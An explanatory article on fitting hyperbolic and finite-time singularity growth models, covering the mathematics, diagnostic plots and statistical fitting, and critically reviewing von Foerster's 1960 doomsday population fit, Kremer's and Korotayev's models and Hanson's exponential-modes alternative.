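# Fitting hyperbolic growth and finite-time singularity models to accelerating data

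## How growth that feeds on itself reaches infinity at a finite date

Hyperbolic growth is so fast that the curve describing it reaches infinity at a finite date. It is a kind of superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time and doubling times shrink. Exponential growth, such as money at compound interest, has a fixed percentage growth rate and a fixed doubling time, so it eventually exceeds any bound but is finite on every date. Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves, nearly all based on the same short equation, to world population, world output, asset prices and, more recently, measures of progress in artificial intelligence. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that reaches infinity in November 2026.

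### The equation and its solution

Write y for whatever is growing: people, dollars of output, a share price. The model is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where dy/dt is the amount y gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s is the growth rate when y equals 1. The power B, the feedback exponent, fixes how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. If B is 0, the growth rate is s at every level and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate, and the name for this case is simple hyperbolic growth. At B = 0.5 a doubling of y raises the growth rate by about 41%.

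To solve the equation for B above zero, put everything containing y on one side, y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting level y0 at time 0:

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s·B·t

The left-hand side shrinks towards zero as y grows. The right-hand side falls at a constant speed, so it must hit zero, and at that moment y is infinite. This is the singularity date:

t_c = 1/(s·B·y0^B)

Since s·y0^B is the growth rate at the start, the singularity lies 1/(B × growth rate) ahead, and the same rule holds from any later point on the curve. A quantity growing at 2% a year with B = 1 is 50 years from the singularity; once its growth rate reaches 4%, it is 25 years away. When B is small, small changes in B shift the date a lot. At 2% growth, the singularity is 500 years away if B = 0.1 and 1,000 years away if B = 0.05, and there is no singularity if B = 0.

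The time remaining is proportional to y^(−B), so every doubling of y multiplies it by 2^(−B). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because their lengths form a geometric series with a finite sum. Here is the case of y0 = 1 and s = 0.02 a year, with a middle column near the values that economists have estimated for world output:

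| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 34.7 years | 28.8 years | 25 years |
| Second doubling | 34.7 years | 19.7 years | 12.5 years |
| Third doubling | 34.7 years | 13.4 years | 6.25 years |
| Tenth doubling | 34.7 years | 0.9 years | 18 days |
| t_c | none | year 91 | year 50 |

All three curves start at 2% a year and stay close for a long while, so most of the data that could distinguish the exponential from the simple hyperbola comes late. The exponential is at 1.6 in year 25, when the simple hyperbola is at 2. They reach 2.5 and 10 in year 45, and 2.7 and 50 in year 49.

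Small changes to the feedback rule shift t_c considerably. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, start a population at 2% growth and double the growth rate each time the population doubles. Their growth rate rises only when a doubling is complete, whereas in the last column of the table it rises continuously. Their first doubling therefore takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years, compared with 50 in the continuous case.

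The phrase "doubling time" can mislead in a similar way. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by the current growth rate gives the true doubling time only for exponential growth. In the B = 1 example, it gives 35 years for a doubling that takes 25 years. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give an example from a model of AI software progress with B = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is ln 2 divided by the current growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and the singularity comes after 16.65 months. If 4.5 months is how long the first doubling takes, the singularity comes after 19 months.

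### Where the feedback comes from

Exponential growth already involves some feedback, since more people have more children. Hyperbolic growth also requires the growth rate per head to rise, and the usual explanation is ideas. Everyone can use a better way of ploughing at once, whereas a plough works only one field at a time. More people or more output leads to more ideas, each idea raises productivity everywhere, and the larger economy can then pay for still more ideas.

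Roodman (2020) gives a numerical example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles everything except technology, output doubles, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If it doubles technology too, output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest, so each input, including technology, rises from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. The growth rate has risen, since output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. This acceleration need not occur if the growth rate of technology is set from outside the model, as it was in the standard economic growth models of the 1950s.

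*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) derives the exponent B from a pair of equations. In the first, the growth rate of population is proportional to accumulated knowledge, and in the second, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to population. Knowledge then rises linearly with population, so the growth rate of population equals a constant plus a multiple of population. While population is small, the constant dominates and growth is nearly exponential. Once population is large, the other term dominates and growth becomes simple hyperbolic, with B = 1.

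Weaker links give a smaller B. In the AI model that Li and colleagues start from, B is the responsiveness of research output to added research labour, minus a term for how fast ideas get harder to find. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, B drops to zero or below and there is no singularity. The feedback can also come from something other than ideas. Sornette and Cauwels attribute the feedback in market bubbles largely to imitation, with a rising price drawing in buyers who push it up further. In some bubble models, the price stays finite at t_c and only its slope becomes infinite.

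### Curves that are easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. Ord (2026) gives the general test in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If y grows at a speed f(y), then climbing a small step dy takes a time dy/f(y), and y reaches infinity at a finite date only if these times, added up from y0 to infinity, have a finite sum. When f(y) is a power of y, the sum is finite for any power above 1. But the sum is infinite for f(y) = y·ln y, even though this function also grows faster than y. The solution in that case is double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of y itself grows exponentially. Such a quantity might go from 10 to 100 in ten years, to 10,000 in the next ten and to 100 million in the ten after that, but it stays finite at every date and so has no t_c.

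Superexponential growth doesn't always reach infinity at a finite date. Ord imagines growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the rate keeps gaining ten points a month, y follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. In a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1/(B·(t_c − t)), so it gains more each month than the month before.

S-shaped curves raise a different difficulty. The logistic curve, the standard example, has a growth rate of s·(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling. It is close to exponential far below the ceiling and flattens out near it. A hyperbolic process can also run into a ceiling, and Ord thinks something like this would probably end any real explosion. But early data barely constrain K. In a worked logistic example in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle stretches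 alone left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that choosing a formula with few parameters will produce a ceiling from early data, but with spurious certainty, because the precision comes from the formula. The same objection applies to a singularity date, since a hyperbolic formula with B above zero always produces one.

A ceiling can even cause the singularity. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, new technology makes room for more people, so the ceiling rises more than proportionally with population. This turns the logistic equation into a hyperbolic one.

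### Two diagnostic plots

Plotting y against time is a poor way to tell these curves apart, because they all bend upwards. Two other plots do better.

One test plots the growth rate against the level. *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (Nielsen, 2015) lists the shapes that different kinds of growth produce. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth a falling straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling, and simple hyperbolic growth a straight line rising from the origin. A rising line that starts above the origin, as in Yakovenko's population equation, also leads to a singularity. For other values of B the plot is curved, but it becomes a straight line with slope B when both axes are logarithmic.

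Double-exponential growth also rises on this plot, but its slope gradually decreases. As y goes from 10 to 100, ln y doubles, which matches a feedback exponent of 0.30. From 100 to 1,000, ln y rises by half, which matches an exponent of 0.18. Someone with data covering only a factor of ten could easily report B = 0.3 and a singularity date for a series that has no singularity. Growth rates calculated directly from neighbouring data points can also fluctuate enough to hide the trend, so Nielsen recommends smoothing the series first.

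The other plot shows 1/y against time. When B = 1, this is a falling straight line that crosses zero at t_c. Yakovenko notes that physicists routinely use this method for quantities that diverge, and knows of no demographic paper that had applied it to population. It lets an analyst read off the date with a ruler, but that date can be misleading. For exponential growth, 1/y never reaches zero, yet any short stretch of it looks straight. At 2% growth, a line drawn along that stretch reaches zero 50 years later, whatever the starting year. With B = 0.55, in the example above, a line drawn at the start reaches zero in year 50 and one drawn in year 45 reaches it in year 70, while the true date is year 91. If the predicted date keeps getting later as new data arrive, this suggests that B is smaller than the analyst assumed.

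Two other plots don't assume that B = 1. The first is log y against log(t_c − t), which gives a straight line for any B but requires choosing t_c first. Yakovenko considers this method suitable for finding the exponent but problematic for finding the date. The second is the reciprocal of the growth rate against time. For any hyperbolic curve, this is a straight line with slope −B that reaches zero at t_c. It doesn't require choosing t_c first, but all the noise in the measured growth rates carries over into the plot.

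### What the infinity means

Hardly anyone who fits these curves expects an actual infinity. Roodman interprets an infinity in a model as a sign that the model is less accurate outside a certain range of conditions, because a factor that was negligible within that range starts to matter.

Time lags are a likely reason for growth to leave the hyperbolic path. The equation assumes that each gain feeds back at once, but ideas take time to spread and machines take time to build. If each round of feedback in the B = 1 example takes at least a year, the equation stops describing the process soon after the fifth doubling, which ends in year 48 with y at 32, because the sixth would have to take about nine months. The fit up to that point shows no sign of the problem. Growth can still be fast afterward. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* shows that a process moving in discrete steps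 follows the hyperbolic path until its doubling time is about as short as one step, then crosses over to double-exponential growth. Ord proves more generally that a feedback loop whose duration has a lower limit cannot produce a singularity, however large the gain on each round. For human population, Yakovenko suggests that the relevant limit is a lifetime, and that the curve should break once t_c is about a lifetime away.

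Infinity is sometimes a harmless result, so whether a singularity signals a breakdown depends partly on what y measures. In Ord's example, the average time a machine runs between failures becomes infinite when the machine becomes perfectly reliable, while the share of tasks it completes correctly only rises to 100%.

### Fitting the curve to data

Two standard statistical methods can estimate s, B and t_c from a real series. *Least squares* finds the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. Analysts of growth usually measure the gaps in log y, because otherwise the last few, very large values would dominate the fit. *Maximum likelihood* starts from an explicit model of the random deviations and finds the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed with equal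 variance, the two methods give the same answer.

A *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary if chance had produced a different set of deviations. If the model is right, the true value lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. The resulting range for t_c can be wide. For example, if B is estimated at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.15, its range runs from 0 to 0.6. At 2% growth, B = 0.6 puts the singularity 83 years away, smaller positive values put it later, and B = 0 means there is none.

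*Out-of-sample testing* means fitting the model to part of the data and checking its forecasts against data left out of the fit. Roodman, for instance, fits a model of world output to figures up to 1700 and checks its forecast for 1820. Such a test can expose a curve that fits the past closely only because its parameters were adjusted to match it.

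## Curves fitted to world population, and what happened next

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population, and the curve has since had an unusually long out-of-sample test. It stayed within about 15% of the recorded totals until 2000 and then failed completely. The growth rate had stopped rising by about 1970, when the population was still above the curve, so anyone who compared only totals could have missed the change for more than twenty years.

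### A population that forms coalitions

The three authors worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with the usual view in population biology that crowding lowers the growth rate, because animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The logistic curve includes this effect, and biologists had found that it fitted populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

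Von Foerster and colleagues thought that a species whose members can communicate might, unlike others, grow faster per head as its population rises. People can form coalitions, and a species whose members are all linked closely enough resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might make a more effective coalition, with better protection from hazards and better living conditions.

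Their equation for the population N is the hyperbolic model with B = 1/k, and its solution in their notation is

N = K/(t_c − t)^k

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from year 0 to 1958, after removing any that seemed to be copies of others, though according to a note they left the 1958 estimate out of the calculations. Least squares gave t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50, k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7% (root mean square deviation). Since k = 0.990 means that B is about 1.01, growth was very nearly simple hyperbolic. The fitted t_c falls in mid-November 2026, and Yakovenko explains that they chose Friday the 13th as a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

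On the fitted curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was about 1.5% in 1960, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.503.)

The margin of 5.5 years covers only scatter around the formula, and may be too narrow even for that, because standard errors of this kind assume independent deviations. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that all the population figures for past centuries come from some sort of statistical regression. Such figures can share errors and are likely to be smoother than the real history.

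Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about 10 years. They did not show their calculations. These margins measure agreement with the date fitted in 1960, so at most they show that the estimate would have become more stable over the centuries. As a share of the time remaining, the margin fell only from about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth to about a seventh for both Napoleon and 1960.

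### Four good decades

The table compares the formula's values with the recorded totals, in billions of people. The third column shows what the population would have been if growth had stayed at 1.48% a year, the formula's rate for 1960. Most of the recorded figures are the milestones that Johansen and Sornette list. The 1994 figure comes from Moffett (1994), and the 2023 figure comes from the World Bank series that Yakovenko uses.

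| Start of year | Hyperbola | Constant 1.48% growth | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.8 | just under 8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |

The formula gives 5.0 billion for 1990, a total the world had already reached in 1987. Until the mid-1990s the hyperbola was more accurate than constant growth. By 2000 they were about equally wrong, with the hyperbola 14% too high and constant growth 17% too low. In 2023 the hyperbola gave nearly six times the actual population, while constant growth was 12% too low. The stated uncertainty does not account for the hyperbola's error, since moving t_c two standard errors later, to 2038, and leaving the other constants unchanged still gives 12.4 billion for 2023.

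The predicted date, 13 November 2026, has now passed. The World Bank put world population at 8.062 billion in mid-2023. If it has since grown by about 70 million a year, roughly the current pace, about 8.3 billion people were alive on that date.

World population's departure from the hyperbola is visible earlier in growth rates than in totals. The average growth rate was 2.1% a year as the population went from 3 to 4 billion, 1.7% from 4 to 5 billion, and 1.5% from 5 to 6 billion. On the hyperbola, it rose over the same periods from 1.7% to 2.1% and then 3.0%. Each billion still took less time to add than the one before (14, 13 and 12 years), even though the growth rate was falling. Johansen and Sornette date the all-time peak in the growth rate to 1970, at 2.1%, and other series put it in the 1960s. The total stayed ahead of the curve until about 1994 because growth in the 1960s had been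 faster than the formula required, and that lead took about two decades to disappear.

According to Moffett, the population kept rising because developing countries had a very large share of young people, who went on to have children even as the growth rate fell. He calculated that the population would double by 2035 if it kept growing at the 1994 rate. That pace would have given about 9.1 billion people in 2023, a billion more than there were. Assuming constant growth in 1960 had instead given a forecast that was too low.

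### The argument with the demographers

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the exchanges that followed the 1960 paper. *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, and in 1962 von Foerster's group published another piece, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

Demographers usually calculate births, deaths and migration separately, by age group and region. They call the result a projection, which shows what follows if the assumptions hold, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle makes the infinity conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, but the text contains the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to the need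 for birth control. The paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. At the death rates of the time, it would have had to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

If the date was only a conditional projection, slower growth does not refute it. But then the good match up to the 1990s is weaker evidence for the theory, since the authors had not claimed the condition would hold.

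The two sides also disagreed about whether to study totals or their components. Johansen and Sornette, writing forty years later, defend using totals with an example from materials science. A material under stress gives off small bursts of sound as it cracks, and they argue that the sum of these sounds predicts when the material will break much better than studying the separate bursts in detail. World population is a poor example for their case because the decisive change was in birth rates, and a curve fitted to totals has no term for births.

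Two later articles on Umpleby's list revisited the forecast. James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby's own 1987 article described world population as "still ahead of schedule". The recorded population that year was 5.0 billion, compared with 4.7 billion from the formula. This was less ominous than it sounds, because the growth rate had been falling for about seventeen years. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), a short popular account, says the equation stayed on track through 1973. That is generous, since by 1974 the recorded total was 14% above the curve, twice the typical gap in the original fit.

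### A date that moved with the data

On a hyperbola, the growth rate at time t is k/(t_c − t). A late singularity date t_c with a large k can therefore give the same growth rate as an early one with a small k, and the two are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Johansen and Sornette found many solutions whose errors differed by only a few per cent.

Most of their population fits use a hyperbola with added oscillations that speed up as t_c approaches, a form they had already used for stock market crashes. To check how robust the date was, they repeated the fit after removing some of the latest figures. The table's last column gives the 1960 growth rate each fit implies when the oscillations are left out.

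| Data and fit | t_c | k | B = 1/k | Growth rate in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 2027 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.5% |
| Johansen and Sornette, to 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.6% |
| To 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.5% |
| To 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 0.81 | 1.5% |
| To 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1.4% |
| To October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.4% |
| To the late 1990s, without oscillations | 2078 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 1.6% |

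The growth rates hardly differ, yet the singularity dates span half a century. More telling, the fitted singularity was 64 years away with data up to 1970 and still 62 years away with data up to October 1999. If t_c were a fixed feature of the process, it should have been about thirty years closer by then.

Johansen and Sornette treat the fit ending in 1970 as an outlier and summarize the singularity dates from the others as 2052 ± 10, which they call rather well constrained. But removing the oldest figures instead of the newest left the date between 2053 and 2059, so the shift came from the recent figures, in which growth was slowing. The fits with oscillations also have seven adjustable constants for at most 19 data points.

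Yakovenko reports smaller exponents from the same work, 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and takes them as support for simple hyperbolic growth in population. This seems to be a mix-up, because in Johansen and Sornette's results those exponents belong to a world stock market index, with assumed dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060.

Judging a fit by eye is no more reliable. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula, suggests that a date around 2100 with k = 1.17 fits reasonably well. In 1960 that curve grows by 0.8% a year, about half the rate of every curve in the table.

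Johansen and Sornette knew that growth had slowed since 1970. In their view, real systems always round off a mathematical singularity, and the slowdown meant humanity was entering the transition. They compare this process to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction stops it. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because acceleration counts as evidence for the singularity and so does a slowdown close enough to t_c. They count 80 years as close, because it is only 4% of the period they studied.

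### A peak instead of an infinity

Yakovenko fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a t_c of 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. But this hyperbola fits only the period after about 1700. Before then, population followed a much slower accelerating curve, with a singularity in 3130. If it had stayed on that curve, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

This casts doubt on the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's figures, evidence from their own times would have pointed to a date about eleven centuries after 2026. The 1960 formula also fits newer estimates of the distant past poorly. It gives about 95 million people for year 0, while Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of 300 million. Von Foerster and his colleagues ran the formula back further and found that it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long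 before the universe began.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose roughly linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million per additional billion people. This fits the explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because two quantities that both rise steeply over the same three centuries will tend to correlate whatever the cause.

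After 2000 the plot of 1/N stops following the straight line towards zero and bends upwards. To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrows a formula from physics known as an avoided crossing:

1/N = √((t_c − t)² + w²)/C

Far from t_c, the constant w makes little difference and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. At t_c the population reaches a maximum of C/w, then falls along a mirror image of its rise. With w at 32 years and t_c at 2030, the fitted population peaks at 8.23 billion and falls to about 5.8 billion, roughly its 1998 level, by 2062.

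This curve closely matches the recorded totals from 1700 to 2023, but it doesn't match the growth rates well. Its growth rate is about 1.4% in 1970 and peaks at about 1.6% in the late 1990s, while the recorded rate was 2.1% in 1970 and has mostly fallen since. The curve puts the slowdown almost three decades too late, which is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on how fast growth is slowing.

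Since 2023, the world's population has grown faster than Yakovenko's curve predicted. On the curve, the world gains about 47 million people in the year after mid-2023 and 32 million in the year to mid-2026, and the total reaches 8.19 billion in November 2026. At the actual pace of roughly 70 million a year, the total would have passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The comparison is inexact because Yakovenko fitted the World Bank's totals, which are slightly lower than the UN's in recent years. Even so, the predicted peak already looks too low and probably too early. Yakovenko's research page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, last updated in February 2026, still gave 2030 as the date of the peak.

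In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko expects later UN revisions to move the peak earlier, as recent ones have done, and points out that it comes much earlier in some low-fertility scenarios. Yakovenko also writes that a delay of a decade or two would not alter the main findings. This is fair on a scale of millennia, but such a delay would count against the formula, since Yakovenko found that no choice of w could make it fit the data after 2000 if t_c was 2040 or 2050.

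The forecast also depends on how the hyperbola is rounded off. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier limited the number of people added each year instead of the population itself. His curve matches the same kind of hyperbola in the past, but it then levels off at a ceiling and never declines. Kapitza first expected the yearly increase to peak around 2007 and later moved the date to 2000. Yakovenko rejects this version because neither date agrees with 2030, the date indicated by the plot of 1/N. The mismatch is a good reason to doubt Kapitza's curve, but it does not show that a curve with a peak and a symmetrical fall should replace it, because the hyperbolic part of the data does not determine what happens after it ends.

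### Why growth slowed

The growth rate of world population is the birth rate minus the death rate. Death rates fell first, which sped up growth, and birth rates fell later, which slowed it. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Scholars still disagree about which causes of the fall in births mattered most. Proposed causes include economic development, the education of women, lower infant mortality, city life and family planning programmes.

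World population could not have followed the hyperbola indefinitely. The 1960 formula requires growth of about 26% a year at the start of 2023. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the world's people, so even if nobody died, nearly every one of them would have had to give birth every year. Growth therefore had to fall below the formula by about then for biological reasons, but it began to do so about half a century earlier, when families were still having far fewer children than is biologically possible.

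This is a problem for explanations in which any such singularity must produce a slowdown. The growth rate peaked 60 years before t_c, which fits Yakovenko's argument that the curve should break about a lifetime before the singularity. But the same argument would apply if rising mortality had stopped growth. Unlike a single worldwide timescale, the demographic transition explains why falling birth rates slowed growth instead, and why growth slowed at different times in different countries.

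The coalition argument failed at the link between prosperity and population growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues took a population's growth rate to reflect, in a sense, its standard of living. This was a fair approximation over most of history, because better technology mainly allowed more people to live and left them little richer. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of long-run growth on that assumption. Once birth rates began to fall, prosperity no longer led to faster population growth and increasingly went with smaller families, even though people could still produce ideas and ideas could still raise output.

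## Regressions and rival models of long-run economic growth

A close fit to levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because population and world output were small for most of history and very large at the end. Many formulas that stay low and then rise sharply will pass near the recorded points. A stricter test is to regress the average growth rate over each interval on the size of the population or economy at the start of that interval. A slope of zero means exponential growth, and a straight line rising from the origin means simple hyperbolic growth. The residuals can also show whether a straight line was the right shape.

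In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer ran this test on a million years of population estimates and supplied the economic theory that the 1960 doomsday paper lacked.

### Kremer's model and its test

In the model, output equals A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is about two-thirds. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, so income per head falls as population rises.

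The next assumption is Malthusian. Population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income keeps returning to that level. Population can therefore rise permanently only if technology improves. With α at two-thirds, each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something useful however many other people there are, and everyone can use the invention. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the pieces together gives

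growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

which is the hyperbolic model with B = 1.

Kremer also considers a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which technology gains g·p^ψ·A^φ per year. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. In this version

B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ)

Setting both exponents to 1 gives the simple model. If each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage (φ = 0), B is two-thirds and there is still a singularity. B falls to zero only if φ is as low as −2, which would mean that ideas get harder to find very quickly as technology advances.

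Unlike the 1960 theory, Kremer's includes a way for the acceleration to end. If population takes time to respond to better technology, income per head rises gradually. Once people are rich enough to want fewer children, population growth falls.

Kremer's test used 37 growth rates, the last for the 1980s. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03, and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Population explained 92% of the variance in growth rates. The slope barely changed when he dropped the data from before 200 BC, and three other published population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

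The residuals are less reassuring because they appear to be correlated over time. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated, and lower when residuals of the same sign come in runs. Kremer's full-sample regressions give 1.10 and 0.84. Allowing for breaks in 200 BC and 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73, but needing those breaks weakens the case that a single law fits the whole period.

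Kremer then estimated B from the data. Weighting long intervals more heavily, he got 1.03 (standard error 0.08) with data through the 1980s and 1.22 (0.11) with data through the 1960s. Without weights, the printed table gives 1.43 for the longer sample and 0.91 for the shorter one. These two entries are probably swapped, because the formula printed alongside would give growth of about 3.8% a year in the 1980s, twice the recorded rate. Kremer advises treating the estimates with caution, since a wide range of values fits nearly as well.

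Kremer's other test compares regions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the largest region would have had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when Columbus restored contact. The last column shows the densities his model gives when he sets its one free constant to match the Old World.

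| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, and the Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out. Kremer calculates that chance alone would produce this order for the four inhabited regions one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

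These odds are too generous, because they assume that nothing else important varied with area. A larger land mass also has more climates and more wild species worth domesticating. The model also fits the population densities less well than their ranking. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas, and to match the Old World, the feedback would have to be about six times as strong as in the regression. The comparison is decent evidence that isolated small populations advance slowly, but it provides little evidence about whether B is 1, 0.5 or something else.

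### A fit that explains 99.86% of the variance

World output offers a second series to test, and on the face of it a much better fit. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, takes the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world GDP from the year 1 to 1973 and finds that they follow

G = C/(t_c − t)²

with t_c at 2005.56, or 23 July 2005. The square corresponds to B = 0.5. Korotayev derives it from a model much like Kremer's, in which the surplus each person produces above subsistence rises in proportion to population, so that the total surplus rises with its square. The fit has an R² of 0.9986, meaning that it explains 99.86% of the variance in the estimates.

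Korotayev did not offer the date as a forecast. It had passed by the time he published, and he holds that the pattern lasted only until the 1970s. But the fit shows why R² is a poor test of a model on a series like this one. Nearly all the variance comes from the last few values, which are far larger than the rest. For the year 1, the formula gives world output of $4.3 billion, or about $25 a year for each of the 170 million people in Kremer's data. Maddison's estimate is roughly $100 billion, more than twenty times as much. This error hardly changes R², because $100 billion is tiny next to the $16 trillion of 1973.

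A curve with no singularity fits almost as well as Korotayev's. It is the sum of a constant $600 billion and an amount that grows by 5.3% a year and reaches $15.5 trillion in 1973. This is absurd as a history of the world economy, yet it explains nearly 99% of the variance in Maddison's ten benchmark years up to 1973. Extended to 1998, Korotayev's curve gives $304 trillion and this one gives $57 trillion, while Maddison's figure is about $34 trillion. Output kept growing through the supposed singularity and, according to Open Philanthropy, doubled between 2000 and 2019.

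The theory also has an internal difficulty. Korotayev describes the growth of population and of output as two sides of the same coin. If output depends on the square of population, both should become infinite on the same day, but his date for output is 21 years earlier than the date for population published in 1960, which he also quotes. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* found a shared date of 2052, give or take ten years. The estimated date also depends on the period used. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts extrapolated from separate periods. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implied a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied one in about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied one in the late twentieth century.

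### Rivals without a built-in singularity

The demographer Ronald Lee had published a model in 1988 with the same two-way link between population and technology. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt more productive methods. In his version, every doubling of population adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate, which leads to double-exponential growth with no t_c.

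Kremer's population figures don't fit that pattern well. Between the year 1 and 1800, each doubling of the population added about 0.2 percentage points to its growth rate, and between 1800 and the 1960s each added about 0.8. Kremer also objects on theoretical grounds that if hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but incomes and the pace of invention rose together.

A more radical alternative drops the smooth acceleration altogether. The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last. In Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, a new mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy and grows at its own steady rate until it dominates. He fits two versions to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. One is a plain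 sum of four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, combines three with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. The economy switches to whichever is bigger abruptly when *a* is large and slowly when *a* is near zero.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
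| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The typical error is 1.7% for this version and 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, whose singularity falls in 2004. But we would expect Hanson's versions to fit more closely, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three.

The projections assume that the next transition will resemble earlier ones. If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as earlier transitions did, output would double every one to three weeks. The date is much less certain. Hanson gets 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode he uses as a guide and how he counts. The first two had already passed. In his final abstract, Hanson is more guarded, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time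 measured in days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes a test of whether, within about a century, the economy switches in less than five years to doubling every month or faster, as his model predicts.

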